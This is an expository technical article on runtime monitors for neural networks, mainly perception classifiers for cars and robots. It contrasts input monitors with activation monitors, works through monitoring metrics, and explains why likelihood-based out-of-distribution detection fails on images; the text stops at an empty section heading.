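# Monitoring a neural network by its inputs alone: ease of use and bias from training data

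## What a monitor does and where it can look

An input monitor runs beside a neural network, inspects only the data going into it, and raises an alarm when people should not trust the network's answer. The main alternative, an activation monitor, inspects the numbers the network computes while producing that answer. Input monitors are easier to add to a system because a team can build one without access to the network's internals. But an input monitor learns what is normal or acceptable only from the examples the team fits it to, so gaps and errors in those examples carry over into its alarms. Engineers first distinguished the two kinds of monitor in work on cameras and sensors in cars, robots and industrial plant, but the distinction applies equally to language models.

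Monitors exist because testing before deployment can miss errors. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network learns its task from examples, so it has no written specification to check it against, and that images vary in too many ways for a test to cover them all. Once the network is running, a monitor has to judge each case without being given the correct answer.

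### A road-image classifier and its monitor

A network might, for example, sort images from a car's front camera into "clear road", "vehicle" and "pedestrian". The input x is one image, given as a long list of pixel brightnesses. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. We write h(x) for the activations at a chosen layer. The last layer produces the output f(x), which here is three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.02, 0.07 and 0.91. The class with the largest number is the network's answer, and that number is its confidence.

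The monitor uses a scoring rule and a threshold. The rule reduces whatever the monitor reads to a single number, which is higher for more suspicious cases. If the number exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The team fits the rule to reference data, often the same images used to train the classifier.

Deciding how the car should respond to an alarm is a separate and difficult design problem. Common choices are to hand control back to the driver or to brake. Ferreira and colleagues note that a handover is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway. Needless alarms therefore carry safety risks of their own.

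### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The classifier already produces what looks like a ready-made score, its largest class probability. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes the classic rule, which is to accept the answer if this probability reaches a threshold and otherwise reject the case and pass it to a human expert. The rule works where classes overlap. A shape at dusk that could be a pedestrian or a signpost should give middling probabilities, and most errors on familiar kinds of data should occur where classes overlap in this way.

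It does much worse on inputs unlike anything in the training data, and we can work out why from a formula in the same paper. Suppose a sensor gives a single reading x, and "clear" and "blocked" are equally common. Readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on −1 for "clear" and +1 for "blocked". The probability of "blocked" is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.88 at x = 1. At x = 10 it is 0.999999998, although a reading of 10 is nine standard deviations from the center of the "blocked" readings and probably means that the sensor has broken. A rule that rejects readings when this probability is below 0.9 would reject the readings of 0 and 1 but accept the reading of 10.

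This happens because a class probability compares the known classes with each other. It is how well one class explains the input, divided by how well all the known classes together explain it. If every class explains the input badly, the one that explains it least badly can still get nearly all the probability. Softmax, the function that produces the road classifier's three numbers, has the same property because it rescales the last layer's values to add up to 1, whatever the input. Bishop therefore lists the distribution of the input data among the things an engineer must understand before judging how reliable a prediction is.

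Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, report that deep networks often make confident errors on data that differ from their training and test sets, such as the data a robot normally encounters outdoors. Researchers have since found ways to adjust softmax values to better separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues find that these methods have some success but seem to perform worse at catching the network's actual errors.

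### Inputs, activations and outputs

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) shows in one diagram where a monitor can get its data. The first part of the network turns the input x into an internal representation, which is h(x) in the road classifier, and the second part turns that representation into the output. A monitor can read the input, the representation or the output. For the car, these are the camera image, the activations the image produces, and the answer "pedestrian, 0.91". An output monitor might also compare answers over time, for instance by raising an alarm when a detected object repeatedly disappears and reappears in successive video frames. Of the sixteen methods from 2019 to 2024 that the paper tabulates, seven read only activations.

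Ferreira and colleagues use the same three places and add a fourth, data from other sensors, such as a laser scanner used to check whether the road is where the network puts it. They first distinguish mechanisms built into the network from independent components attached to it. A network trained from the start to output "reject" when uncertain has a built-in mechanism, and changing that mechanism means retraining the whole network. An activation monitor reads internal values but is still an external component in this scheme, because a separate team can add it later without changing the network.

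The categories are less distinct than the diagram suggests. One published monitor measures how much an image can change before the network's answer changes, on the theory that a small change is enough for maliciously altered images. Schotschneider and colleagues classify it as input monitoring. Ferreira and colleagues classify methods of this type as output monitoring, which seems better, since measuring that change requires the network's outputs. A stricter definition settles such cases by requiring that an input monitor never read the monitored network's weights, activations or outputs when it runs. The definition does not restrict how the monitor is built. Some robotics teams train a monitor on a record of images where the perception network failed in the past. It is still an input monitor, because it reads only images when it runs.

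The same test applies to monitors for a language model, a network that takes in text and produces text. A classifier that reads only the user's prompt and decides whether to let it through is an input monitor. A classifier that reads the model's reply, alone or with the prompt, is not an input monitor, even if it is a separate program that never reads the model's activations. A classifier that reads the activations the prompt produces inside the model is an activation monitor. Language model monitors often flag harmful requests, while the car's monitor flagged likely mistakes, but the score and threshold work in the same way.

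### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose the road classifier learned from images of dry daylight driving, and a monitor scores ten new images. Images from the same source as the reference data are in-distribution, and the others are out-of-distribution. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Image | In or out of distribution | Network's answer | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog crossing the road | out | wrong | 0.95 |
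| Pedestrian in thick fog | out | wrong | 0.88 |
| Empty road under fresh snow | out | right | 0.74 |
| Vehicle against a low sun | in | right | 0.66 |
| Overturned truck | out | wrong | 0.52 |
| Vehicle at a busy junction | in | right | 0.45 |
| Pedestrian on a crossing | in | right | 0.38 |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | in | wrong | 0.30 |
| Vehicle on a straight road | in | right | 0.21 |
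| Empty road at noon | in | right | 0.12 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor raises five alarms. Two are false, the snow and the low sun, because the network handled both images correctly. The monitor also misses one of the network's errors, the half-hidden pedestrian. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes both false alarms, but the monitor then misses the overturned truck as well. Lowering it to 0.25 removes every miss but doubles the false alarms to four.

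AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a monitor ranks cases without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case the monitor should flag scores higher than a randomly chosen case it should not. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The table has four wrong answers and six right ones, which makes 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

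That figure depends on what the monitor should flag. If it should flag out-of-distribution images, the split is again four against six, but with the same scores the right image now scores higher in 23 of the 24 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.96. Ferreira and colleagues describe both conventions in the literature and argue for counting the network's errors, partly because networks also fail on in-distribution data.

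FPR95 follows the convention that counts out-of-distribution inputs. It is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only six in-distribution images in the table, reaching 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold must be just above 0.66. The monitor then accepts one of the four out-of-distribution images, the overturned truck, which gives an FPR95 of 25%. Some papers report the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the monitor rejects at that threshold, which here is 75%.

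None of these numbers shows how a monitor will perform when failures are rare. Suppose the network gets ten of 10,000 images wrong. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly handled images produces about 500 false alarms and at most ten true ones, so at most about 2% of alarms are real. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. Ferreira and colleagues warn against using plain accuracy in such imbalanced cases and prefer measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are justified.

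### Two early monitors

Both ways of watching a network go back to the early 1990s. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes small networks that steered the Navlab, a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Each network took in an image of 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through a much smaller set of hidden units, the units between input and output, to 30 output units that encoded a steering direction. The hidden units were too few to store every detail of an image, so training pushed the network to encode what recurred on the training road, such as the position of road edges and lane markings.

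Pomerleau used that limit to measure the network's reliability. A second set of 960 output units, one per pixel, rebuilt the input image from the same hidden units. The network learned both tasks at once from several hundred images, collected in about three minutes while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. In use, the system computed the correlation between the real image and the rebuilt one. Pomerleau chose correlation because it is unaffected by overall differences in brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road. The reconstruction error was one minus the correlation. It was low for familiar scenes and high for scenes with a fork or an extra lane, which the hidden units could not encode.

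On a quarter-mile test road that went from one lane to two, the reconstruction error and the steering error rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92. The test covered only this short stretch, and much of the agreement may come from the single change in lanes. Still, the measure was good enough to use for slowing the vehicle when reconstruction got worse. The system also ran several networks in parallel, each trained on a different type of road, and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. With this method, the Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

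In present terms this is an activation monitor built into the network, since the two tasks shared their hidden units. Pomerleau worried that the sharing might force those units to encode irrelevant detail, although tests had not shown any harm. The remedy would be to give reconstruction its own hidden units. Such a reconstruction network shares only the image and the training data with the steering network, so it is an input monitor. Pomerleau left open how well its error signal would predict steering mistakes.

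Two years later, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed a complaint from industry that nobody could show a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel input as an important potential source of error. His test case was a network for monitoring the flow in oil pipelines that carry several substances at once. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes the measuring problem. Gamma beams cross the pipe along several lines, and a network has to work out the make-up of the flow from the readings, even though the substances can arrange themselves in many different ways.

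Bishop's monitor estimated how densely the training data filled the region around a new input. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reconstruct the reasoning as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the input came from the training distribution, with density p(x), or it is novel and came from somewhere else. Because the distribution of novel inputs is unknown, Bishop gave it a constant density c over a large area. If a fraction α of all inputs is novel, Bayes' theorem makes novelty the more likely explanation exactly when p(x) is less than αc/(1 − α). The right-hand side is constant, so the monitor compares p(x) with a fixed threshold and does not use the monitored network.

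Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) recount in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop fitted the density to data from four classes and successfully used it to detect data from a fifth. They suspect that this success was a coincidence or owed much to the small inputs, which had only sixteen numbers each. Pomerleau's coarse road images had 960, and modern photographs have many thousands. On such photographs, the same rule can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

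## How an input monitor scores an input

Bishop's density rule is one of five common ways to turn an input into a score. The others are measuring simple properties of the signal, trying to rebuild the input from a compressed version, comparing the input with reference data using a separate encoder's features, and applying a classifier trained on labeled examples. Density modeling has the clearest basis in probability theory, but it has trouble with photographs even when the reference data are good.

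### Signal statistics

The simplest monitor computes a few summary numbers for each input and compares them with the same numbers for the reference data. For the road classifier, one such number is the mean brightness m(x), which is the sum of all pixel values divided by the number of pixels. If the mean brightness of the reference images averages μ, with a standard deviation of σ, the score is

|m(x) − μ| / σ

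Suppose μ is 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 and σ is 15. A night image with a mean brightness of 45 then scores 5, which would exceed a threshold of 3 and raise an alarm. A team can build a noise score in the same way from the average difference between neighboring pixels. That difference rises when a faulty sensor adds speckle and falls when fog or a dirty lens blurs the picture.

Ferreira and colleagues find that such methods are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather. Engineers have used them to find water droplets in driving images. The methods mostly miss changes in content. For example, a dog crossing a sunlit road alters a small patch of the image and leaves its mean brightness almost unchanged.

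### Density models

A density model p(x) scores all the pixels together. The team fits the model to make the density of the reference inputs as high as possible, and the monitor raises an alarm when log p(x) falls below a threshold.

Two designs are common for images. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through the D values of an image in order and predicts each one from those before it:

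log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, passes the image through a chain of reversible steps that turn it into a list z of equally many numbers. Training pushes these numbers to look like independent draws from a bell curve. The density is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where p_Z is the bell-curve density and the last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around x. Researchers usually report −log₂ p(x) / D, known as bits per dimension. A lower number means a more likely image.

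In principle, this monitor should catch any rare input, including kinds that nobody anticipated. The total probability over all possible inputs is 1, so a model that raises the density for some inputs must lower it for others. The method can work well when each input is a short list of meaningful measurements. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows gave higher likelihoods to familiar data than to unfamiliar data on several datasets of this kind, but did much worse on photographs.

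### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Its encoder e turns the input into a short list of numbers at the network's narrowest layer, the bottleneck, and its decoder d expands the list into an image again. The team trains both parts to make the copy match the original on the reference data, so the bottleneck comes to encode what those data have in common. The score is the reconstruction error

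‖x − d(e(x))‖

which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the pixels of the original and those of the copy. Unlike Pomerleau's built-in version, an autoencoder used as an input monitor shares no hidden units with the monitored network.

Bui and Marks (2020), in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, call this monitor a watchdog. Their example is a network that sorts pictures into kittens and puppies, so it labels a kumquat as one or the other. Adding a third class for everything else would require examples of everything else, but the watchdog needs only pictures of kittens and puppies. To test the method, they trained a digit classifier and an autoencoder on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The reconstruction error, which could range from 0 to 28, averaged about 2.4 on digits and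 about 7.9 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. Screening out images with a high error improved the classifier's results on an even mix of digits and clothing. This was an easy test, since a jacket fills far more of the image than a handwritten digit does.

An unfamiliar input can still have a low reconstruction error. The images that the decoder can produce form a curved surface within the space of all possible images, and the error is roughly the input's distance from that surface. As Bui and Marks point out, an unfamiliar image can lie on the surface. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) gives examples from autoencoders trained on a single digit, with the other nine digits as the unfamiliar inputs. Some reconstructed other digits more accurately than many examples of their own digit.

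A wide bottleneck makes the score less effective because it lets the network copy almost anything. For an autoencoder trained on 2s, the AUROC was 0.90 with four units in the bottleneck but only 0.70 with 64. The proposed remedy adds a second term to the score, the Mahalanobis distance between e(x) and the average code of the training images. This distance is measured in standard deviations and allows for correlations between the numbers in the code. With 64 units, adding this term raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.94. In the main comparison, the combined score did better for eight of the ten digits, but for 5s it lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.80.

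Ferreira and colleagues expect autoencoders to detect unusual content more often than signal statistics do, because autoencoders learn a representation of the training images. They also warn that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The monitored network may therefore get an image wrong even when the autoencoder rebuilds it easily.

### Features from a separate encoder

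Two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel if the camera moves slightly, so some monitors compare features from a large pretrained encoder instead of pixels. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, describe several versions of this method, using encoders such as CLIP and DINO that other groups had trained on large and varied image collections. They leave the encoder F unchanged, compute the features f = F(x) of every reference image x, and fit the monitor to those features alone.

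The cheapest score is the cosine similarity between the new image's features f and the mean feature vector f̄ of the reference data:

cos(f, f̄) = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The monitor raises an alarm when the similarity is low. Keser and colleagues also compare the input with each reference image and average the similarities, which takes longer as the reference data grow.

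Both scores can rate an unusual input as more typical than ordinary ones when the reference data contain distinct groups. Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers, day images have features near (1, 0), night images have features near (0, 1), and the two kinds are equally common. The mean is then (0.5, 0.5), and ordinary images of either kind have a similarity of 0.71 to it. An image with features (0.7, 0.7) belongs to neither group, but its similarity to the mean is 1. Averaging the similarities to individual reference images gives the same wrong order, with 0.5 for an ordinary image and 0.71 for the unusual one.

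A Gaussian mixture model avoids this by describing the features as K bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = π₁ N(f; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here N is the bell-curve density, and each cluster k has a weight π_k, a center μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k, which describes its width and shape. With one tight cluster for day and one for night, the odd image gets a low density. Keser and colleagues also use normalizing flows, which can model features as well as pixels, and one-class support vector machines. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the reference features and scores an input by its position relative to that boundary.

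These monitors are meant to detect new objects and changes in conditions such as fog, but they cannot detect a difference that the encoder discards. If the features summarize the whole scene, a small object far down the road may barely affect them, even though the car needs to react to it.

This method is an input monitor even though the features it uses are activations, because they come from the monitor's own encoder. It needs only the camera image, and its score would stay the same if the team replaced the road classifier with a different network. But if the road classifier is itself built on CLIP and the monitor uses the same CLIP features, it counts as an activation monitor, because those features are part of the monitored network. This is true even if the monitor runs on a separate copy of the weights.

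### Classifiers trained on labeled inputs

The last method needs examples of what to flag. The team labels each training input with y = 1 if the monitor should flag it and y = 0 otherwise, and trains a classifier g(x) to estimate the probability that y is 1. Training minimizes the average of

−y log g(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − g(x))

which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. In use, g(x) is the score. A prompt filter for a language model works this way. Its training data are prompts labeled harmful or acceptable, and the filter blocks a new prompt when g(x) exceeds the threshold.

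In robotics, the labels often record where a system failed. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that predicts how well a robot's perception will perform and hands control to a human operator when the predicted performance is poor. Another is trained on sequences that led to earlier handovers to predict when a self-driving car will have to give up control. That monitor uses other data about the car's state as well as the camera image. Ferreira and colleagues value this approach because the labels come from the monitored system and so give the monitor some information about that system's weaknesses. They suspect that access to activations would improve it.

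A labeled classifier can catch inputs that the other methods would miss. If a harmful prompt is worded like thousands of ordinary ones, for example, a density model would not score it as unusual. But the classifier is weak on inputs that its labels do not cover, which can still get a confident score, like the reading from the broken sensor.

A monitor trained on artificial examples of unfamiliar inputs can fail to detect real ones. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell Fashion-MNIST images from copies with randomly altered pixels, then used it to detect MNIST digits. Its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing, because it had learned to recognize altered pixels and the digits had none.

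### When unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods

By 2018, density models could generate convincing small photographs, and Bishop's rule seemed ready for use on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the rule by training Glow on one image collection and computing likelihoods for another. In the main test, they trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks, and compared the likelihoods of those images with the likelihoods of images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The results below are in bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean more likely images.

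| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The density at a typical image of a house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density at a typical photograph of the kind the model was trained on.

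Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The house numbers had higher likelihoods overall, so a few extreme images were not responsible. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, a third type of density model, behaved the same way. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help, and neither would stopping the training early. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods. Images of a single uniform color got the highest likelihoods. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failure.

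Bad reference data cannot explain this failure. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored almost the same as the training photographs, so the model had generalized well to images from the same source. But it did worse than chance at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for this pair in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. Reversing the alarm to flag high likelihoods would replace this failure with another, because the reversed rule would accept all random noise, which the original rule separates perfectly from photographs.

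### The densest point in a Gaussian

A simple distribution shows how a point can have the highest density and still be unlike any typical sample. Take an image of D = 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and draw each number independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let 0 stand for medium gray, positive numbers for lighter values and negative numbers for darker ones. Every sample is then a field of random speckle. The density is

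log p(x) = −(D/2) log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared numbers. The density is highest when every number is 0, which is a perfectly uniform gray image.

In practice, samples from this distribution never land on or near that image. The square of each of a sample's 3,072 numbers averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072 and is nearly always within a few hundred of that. Typical samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the center, give or take 0.7. The chance of a sample landing within even half that distance is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. Yet the log density is 1,536 higher at the center than at a typical sample, so the density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as great.

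The two facts are consistent because probability is density multiplied by volume. In 3,072 dimensions, the shell at distance 55 has so much more volume than the region near the center that it contains almost all the probability, despite its far lower density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) discusses this result, known as the Gaussian annulus theorem. A monitor that flags low densities would score the gray image as the most normal input possible.

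If a second source produced speckle with half the standard deviation, its samples would lie about half as far from the center, and their log density under the first distribution would be about 1,152 higher than that of the first source's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues found that, among real image collections, SVHN similarly "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two have roughly the same average pixel values, but the variances of the three color channels, summed over all pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a restricted type of flow, an approximate calculation from these variances predicts higher likelihoods for SVHN whatever the flow's parameters. In their tests, moving an image's pixels closer to medium gray also raised its likelihood, as this explanation implies.

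One possible repair is to flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. This typicality test uses the score

|log p(x) + H|

where H, the entropy of the distribution, is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. It rejects the uniform gray image easily, because a log density 1,536 above average is 39 standard deviations out. But it accepts any image whose likelihood is about average. Suppose that every number in the left half of an image is 1 and every number in the right half is −1. Then ‖x‖² is exactly 3,072, and the test finds the image perfectly typical, although random speckle would never produce two uniform blocks. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same objection for real data, where unfamiliar images can have the same range of likelihoods as familiar ones.

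### Image complexity and background

Serrà and colleagues traced much of the effect to how complex an image is. A density model can be used to compress an image x to about −log₂ p(x) bits, and images with little detail need few bits, so they tend to get high likelihoods. To test this, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color, and found that the likelihood rose steadily. They then measured the complexity of ordinary images by their size after lossless compression with formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, compressed size and log-likelihood had a correlation below −0.9.

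Their repair subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

The score S is the number of bits per dimension an input takes under the density model minus the number it takes under a general-purpose compressor. A higher S is more suspicious. As an invented example, suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the density model and 5.0 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. Under the density model alone, the photograph would look more suspicious because it takes more bits. But S is −1.5 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number, so the monitor ranks the house number as more suspicious.

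With Glow, this raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was much smaller for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with different classes, where the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. Correcting for complexity helps most when differences in complexity caused the monitor's errors, and the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are equally detailed.

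Ren and colleagues blamed the background of the input. If the background x_B and the meaningful content x_S are independent, then

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

and the background can dominate the sum. In their Fashion-MNIST model, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. MNIST digits are mostly black, so they scored well. To cancel the background, Ren and colleagues trained a second model p₀ on copies of the training images with some pixels randomly replaced, typically 10% to 20% of them. This destroys much of the content but leaves the general background statistics. The new score is the log-likelihood ratio

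LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and a low value is suspicious. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

They also tried a more practical task, recognizing DNA from unknown bacteria. They trained a density model on short sequences from ten known classes and tested it on classes discovered later. The misleading background was the share of the letters G and C in the DNA, which varies widely between bacteria. The ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. The new bacteria were often close relatives of the known ones, and the method did better on more distant classes.

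### Local pixel structure

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside normalizing flows to find out why an image's likelihood is related to its complexity and background. At each step, a typical flow hides some of the pixels, predicts them from the visible ones and rescales the hidden pixels using the prediction. Accurate predictions produce high likelihoods. When the hidden pixels form a checkerboard, the easiest way to predict one is from its neighbors, because adjacent pixels usually have similar colors in nearly all images. So a flow trained only on clothing could fill in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, most easily in large areas of one color.

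Hiding half of the image at a time blocked this shortcut only in the flow's first step, which predicted badly because the top of a digit does not determine the bottom. Later steps made nearly perfect predictions even for digits, because earlier steps had stored information about one half of the image in the other. When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside the flow to limit this copying, the clothing model gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity faces, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

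The training objective does not prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density model, another exists that gives every training image the same density and gives any chosen finite set of other images a density as high as desired. Both models fit the training data equally well, so the network's design and training procedure determine which one is learned. The flows had the capacity to tell the collections apart, and learned to do so when training explicitly lowered the likelihood of house numbers, but that requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

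Flows did much better on features than on pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features per image, taken from an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The flows for SVHN and for the celebrity faces then separated their own data from the others almost perfectly. The flow for CIFAR-10 tended to score CIFAR-10 images higher than SVHN images, as it should, but its AUROC of 0.73 is well short of reliable. Smaller inputs probably don't explain the improvement, since 1,792 is still more than half of the 3,072 pixel values in each image.

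### How the data are represented

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection, which would hold even if a density model were perfect. The density at a point depends on the units and coordinates that describe the data. If a reversible function f converts each input x into z = f(x), the density in the new coordinates is, for a single number,

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′ is the slope of f. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density, although the inputs themselves have not changed.

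Suppose a light sensor gives readings x between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so bright readings are common and dark ones rare. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a density monitor would flag the dark reading first. Now suppose the sensor's software stores z = x³ instead, which contains the same information. Dividing the old density by the slope, 3x², gives the new density, 2x / (3x²) = 2/(3x). This is 6.7 for the dark reading and 0.74 for the bright one, so the monitor now flags the bright reading first. If the software stores x², which also contains the same information, the density is 1 everywhere and the monitor cannot rank the readings.

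Le Lan and Dinh show that for practically any ranking of the inputs, some reversible encoding makes the density follow that ranking. The typicality test depends on the encoding in the same way. Pixel values are one possible encoding, shaped by the camera's processing and the file format, and nobody chose them to make densities meaningful. The result proves that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee that a monitor will detect unusual inputs, but it does not prove that the encoding caused the trouble with house numbers.

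A ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because re-encoding divides both by the same slope. This helps explain the appeal of the repairs by Ren and colleagues and by Serrà and colleagues, which both compare the density model with a second model. But someone has to choose the second model, and the choice amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Bishop's constant density for novel inputs is also such a guess.

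### High density with almost no probability

A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them high densities. The other explanations leave this observation aside, but Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) start from it in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They argue that the house numbers lie in a region with so little volume that the model gives it almost no probability.

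Their example is a mixture of two clouds of points in three dimensions. The main cloud is a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other is a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it contains a small fraction δ of the points. At its center, the thread is denser than the sheet whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it is ten times as dense, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it. House numbers would correspond to the thread and photographs to the sheet, because simpler images vary in fewer ways.

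A point's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data can vary around it, here 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Kamkari and colleagues estimate it from the trained flow by counting the directions in which a small change to z noticeably changes the image. Their monitor accepts an input only if both its likelihood and this dimension are high, so it needs no second density model and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

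They compared this with the earlier fixes on the same flows, and the table gives the AUROC. In the last column, the flow was trained on house numbers, so plain likelihood already works.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
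| Likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Likelihood and local dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

Both earlier repairs made the monitor worse on the easy pair in the last column, a pair that most earlier comparisons left out. The likelihood ratio also did far worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN than the 0.931 that Ren and colleagues reported with PixelCNN++, so its success seems to depend heavily on the density model. The new score avoids these losses, but its 0.655 against faces is still weak. An autoencoder variant designed to detect unfamiliar inputs reached 0.887 on that pair.

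The geometric account conflicts in part with that of Le Lan and Dinh. Kamkari and colleagues find it very plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If so, the true density of CIFAR-10 images would be zero at any SVHN image in every encoding, and a high learned density there would have to be a model error. Le Lan and Dinh reply to this kind of argument that even slight random noise in the images makes the true density positive everywhere. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because a monitor has only the learned density, and both accounts imply that this is not enough by itself.

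The problem remains open for monitors that work on raw pixels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty methods for neural networks, still describes density estimation as the best detection method in theory, a view that Le Lan and Dinh's result contradicts. It adds that the likelihood ratio does not fully solve the problem, because a team must first identify the background statistics of its data and train a model of them. Keser and colleagues instead fit their density models to the features of a pretrained encoder. These features are closer to the image's content than pixels are, but they are still only one encoding of the image, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection also applies to them.

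## How an activation monitor scores an input

An activation monitor scores the monitored network's activations h(x) instead of the input x, though many of its scoring rules resemble an input monitor's. This avoids the mismatch that occurs when a separate encoder or density model responds to different features of an image than the monitored network does.

To build an activation monitor, a team chooses a layer, runs the reference data through the finished network and records that layer's activations for every example. The team then condenses these activations into a summary, which can be a list of on-off patterns, a set of value ranges, a set of averages or stored examples, or a trained classifier. The monitor compares each new input's activations at the same layer with this summary.

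Monitors for image classifiers often have one summary per class and use the one for the class the network predicts. If the road classifier labels a dog "pedestrian", the monitor checks whether the network's activations for the dog resemble its activations for real pedestrians. Teams often leave out reference examples that the network misclassified, so that the summary describes only how the network behaves when it is right.

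### On-off patterns

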